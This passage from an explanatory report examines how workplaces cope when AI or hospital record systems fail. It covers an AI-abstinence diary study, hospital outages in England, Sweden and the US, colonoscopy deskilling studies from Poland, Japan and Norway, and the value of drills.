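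Switching to a backup can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing login or software that works with only one company's model. Ticong suggests testing this by removing the main model from a workflow for a while. Employees should be able to finish the same task with the backup without asking for access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer.

### Four days without language models

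There is little research on what office workers do when they have no AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of ten heavy users of language models in South Korea who were asked to give them up for four working days. Six were university students, and the others were a junior developer, a private English teacher, a content creator and a DJ.

Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, and a teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some put work off until the study ended, or dropped it. Others accepted lower quality; for example, a graduate student stopped perfecting her English in emails to her professor. Asking other people for help felt like imposing on them, but two participants found it more useful than asking an AI. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership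 of it.

The more worrying comments were about skill. The developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. So the study may understate the difficulty of a real outage, which can happen when work is due. On the other hand, Oh and colleagues deliberately recruited people who depended heavily on AI. They didn't measure mistakes or the quality of the work, so the diaries are better evidence of inconvenience than of harm.

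Putting work off is often the best response to a short outage. It was easy for these participants because they knew when they would get their AI back. In an unexpected outage, people may keep waiting until it is too late to finish by hand. A manager could prevent this by deciding in advance how long staff should wait, for example that they will start by hand on anything due that day if the AI isn't back by noon.

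### Hospital computer failures

Hospitals have much more experience of returning to manual work, and often can't delay it. Their best-studied failures involve the systems that store patients' records, prescriptions and test results, rather than AI. When these systems fail, doctors lose information but can still use their own judgement, whereas after an AI failure they usually have the information but lose help with judging it. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence about staffing, data and procedures than about lost skill.

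An unplanned failure forced staff in a London intensive-care unit to move all prescriptions to paper. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues later compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions. Their abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) reports 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked 68% of the charts.

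Six of the errors arose because the offline backup of the patients' charts didn't show how often to give a drug. Those six included five of the nine errors involving medicines that the hospital classed as critical. Someone could have found this gap before the outage by trying to write a prescription from the backup.

It is unclear how many of the 26 errors the outage caused, because there is no count from a normal day. Moving prescriptions between systems is risky even when the computers are working. At the same hospital, Walsh, Metaxa and Mehta followed 79 patients who moved from intensive care to a ward with a different prescribing system. Staff unintentionally left out 269 of 1,145 doses (23%) in the first 24 hours. An outage also switches off the automatic checks that would catch such mistakes, according to *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic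 Pathology*, so errors become more common and harder to notice.

#### Three weeks without electronic test results

For three weeks in 2016, a large teaching hospital in Bradford, England, lost its electronic pathology system, which normally handled about 2,000 samples a day. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 staff some months later for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan and at first underestimated the problem. It went back to paper, asked doctors to request only urgent tests, and cancelled planned operations that might need a blood transfusion.

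Staff also improvised. Surgeons operated first on patients unlikely to need blood, which left time to find blood for the others. Doctors used older test results or the small blood analysers on the wards. An internal review found no recorded harm to patients.

That is encouraging, but the review relied on incidents that staff reported, and people working extra hours in a crisis may report fewer. A pathologist told the researchers about a patient who received unnecessary treatment, without lasting harm, after a sample wasn't checked properly. Junior doctors thought some patients had received fluids they didn't need, because nobody could look up whether an abnormal result was usual for the patient. Some staff thought luck was part of the reason there was no major incident.

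Several consultants were hardly bothered by the loss of routine blood tests. They had trained when doctors ordered fewer tests and were used to relying on examination and the patient's history. Junior doctors found it much harder, which fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who had never worked by hand. But the juniors also said that some consultants were less confident than others, and a doctor can be confident and still be wrong.

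#### Three emergency departments in Sweden

In November 2017 a Swedish county's electronic health records failed after an update, and its three emergency departments went without them for 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, were already measuring workload there, so they could compare the failure with ordinary days. Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6, and the table counts ratings of 4 or more as high.

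| Department | Backup for tracking patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normal → failure | High workload ratings, normal → failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping (regional trauma centre) | Shared digital list | One doctor and two nurses | 3 h 56 min → 4 h 15 min | 28.5% → 38.4% |
| Norrköping (urban hospital) | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min → 4 h 50 min | Not measured |
| Motala (small rural hospital) | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, for triage | 2 h 47 min → 2 h 51 min | 22.9% → 41.0% |

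Norrköping, which had no backup for tracking patients, did worst. Its staff were too busy to record their workload. The number of patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59 although no more patients than usual were arriving, so the average stay must have roughly doubled. Some patients probably waited far longer than the median suggests. Late paper records of when patients left could explain part of the increase.

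A whiteboard is a cheap remedy, but the study can't show that it's the reason Motala's patients hardly waited longer. The department is small enough for staff to see most of their patients, which would help with or without a whiteboard. Staff also had to work much harder, and might not have kept that up for three weeks. Wretborn and colleagues had no data on whether patients came to harm.

#### Whether staff had procedures and followed them

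In *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, Davis describes a US analysis of safety reports from a large health system. It covered 76 incidents over three years, all connected with periods when electronic records were unavailable. About half concerned laboratory tests, often because staff lost track of which sample belonged to which patient. In nearly half the incidents, the procedure for such periods either didn't exist or wasn't followed. Staff carried it out successfully in only 21 (28%).

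This doesn't prove that procedures prevent harm, because an outage that staff handle well may go unreported. The 21 incidents also happened despite the procedures. But a hospital with a written plan evidently can't assume that its staff will use it. In *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*, Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar describe the paper methods staff fall back on as "rarely-practiced".

Outages slow work down even when nobody reports an incident. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which surgical patients affected by an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

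Keeping the data available makes the return to manual work easier. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its main system for 90 minutes but gave staff two backup programs, one to look up patients and one to prescribe. Staff issued 22 prescriptions and took about 19 minutes on average to carry out each one. However, the shutdown was planned and began at 2 a.m.

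### Whether people lose the skill to work unaided

The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

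AI seems to help while it is in use. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of about 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference in change of about five percentage points.

#### The fall in Poland

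Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when the AI is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

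Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking it.

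But at the same time, Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

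The results with AI are another reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they had found before. If AI helped in Poland as it did in the Veterans study, the rate should have risen. Deskilling could explain the drop only if it was severe enough to outweigh the AI's help. A change in patients or pace would be a simpler explanation, because it would lower detection both with and without AI.

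The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real drop in detection, but they are not evidence that doctors began to miss many serious growths.

#### No fall in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better even without it, and the others didn't get worse.

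The doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial on the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI and that none of the doctors were beginners.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) gave a more worrying interpretation of the same data. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, causing them to miss dangerous ones. Doctors without AI had found higher rates of high-grade adenomas (4.6% against 3.0%) and invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%).

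The counts in the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* make the difference look smaller. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Since 79 out of 2,356 patients is only 3.4%, the published percentages are probably shares of all the growths found. AI helps doctors find more small growths, which lowers the share that are dangerous even if doctors miss no dangerous ones. The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, because doctors found 31 without AI and 16 with it. But the cancers averaged two centimetres across, and the team argues that AI makes little difference to finding growths that large, so the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. This dispute is about the effect of AI while doctors are using it, so it has little bearing on the finding about their unaided skill.

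A Norwegian trial tested doctors' skill at colonoscopy after they stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible.

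Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate did not clearly change between the period before AI and the period after its removal. By the last period, these doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience, and some did very few colonoscopies in that period.

| Country | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI | Main weakness |
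|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Screening programme stopped at the same time |
| Japan | In half of the rooms, while using AI in the others | No decline over three years | Experience may have hidden a loss |
| Norway | After the AI had been removed | No clear change | Few doctors, and some with few examinations |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be real but temporary, disappearing once doctors have been without AI for a while. If so, it would matter more in an outage than in a permanent withdrawal, because in an outage the doctor was using AI the day before. However, the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection did not decline.

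In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Given that study's problems and the two later results, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven. Deskilling may be more likely in jobs where AI does the whole task. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel, whereas a developer who pastes in finished code may practise very little.

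A separate worry is that some people have never learned to work without AI. An editorial on the Veterans study warned that trainees could come to rely on AI, which would hide their weak skills until they had to work without it. The little evidence so far is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later work, but it covered only six doctors.

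### Drills and regular unaided work

Switching the AI off regularly is an obvious remedy for deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI.

The Polish doctors still worked regularly without AI, in 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%). If deskilling caused their decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar amount of practice and didn't decline, so the amount can't explain the difference between the two studies. If the problem is attention more than skill, doctors may need feedback on their days without AI more than they need extra days.

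Practice on real patients also means that some of them go without the AI's help. If AI raises detection by five percentage points, working without it one day in 20 lowers average detection by a quarter of a point, or 2.5 patients in every 1,000. Even if this practice prevented the whole six-point fall seen in Poland, it would improve detection overall only if the AI was unavailable on more than about 4% of days. Simulation or recorded examinations are a better way to prepare for rarer outages. Regular unaided work is easier to justify if it also helps doctors notice what the AI misses.

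Measuring unaided performance separately is sensible but needs many cases. An audit would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 825 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in performance like the one in Poland. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before AI. A hospital could therefore monitor a large department this way, but not an individual doctor.

Airline pilots are the usual comparison because they also have to take over from automation. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. This makes deskilling more plausible in other jobs, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough for hospital or office staff.

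Drills test the rest of the fallback, but few healthcare organisations practise their procedures for computer failures, according to the researchers whose work Davis describes. None of the hospital studies compared departments that practised with departments that didn't, so there is no good estimate of how much harm drills prevent. Still, a drill could reveal many of the faults the studies describe, such as London's incomplete backup charts or Norrköping's lack of a patient list. The Swedish failure itself came from a shortage of server capacity. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test before the update, but the organisation rejected it for lack of resources.

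A drill at a quiet hour can make staff too confident in the backup plan. The hospital that shut down its system at 2 a.m. had 1,936 inpatients but needed only 22 prescriptions in 90 minutes, so it tested the backup programs but not whether there were enough staff. An office could instead switch off AI for one team on an ordinary working day, while other teams stand by to take urgent work. It could then compare how many tasks the team finishes and how many errors it makes with a day when it uses AI. Planted errors would help here too, because people working by hand also make mistakes and may no longer have software to catch them.

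The drill should continue until the team has returned to normal work, which includes copying the paper notes into the main system and checking them. In the Swedish departments, staff entered patients' times from paper after the failure. If a nurse writes a new allergy on paper during an outage and nobody copies it, it will be missing from the record that the next doctor and the AI use.
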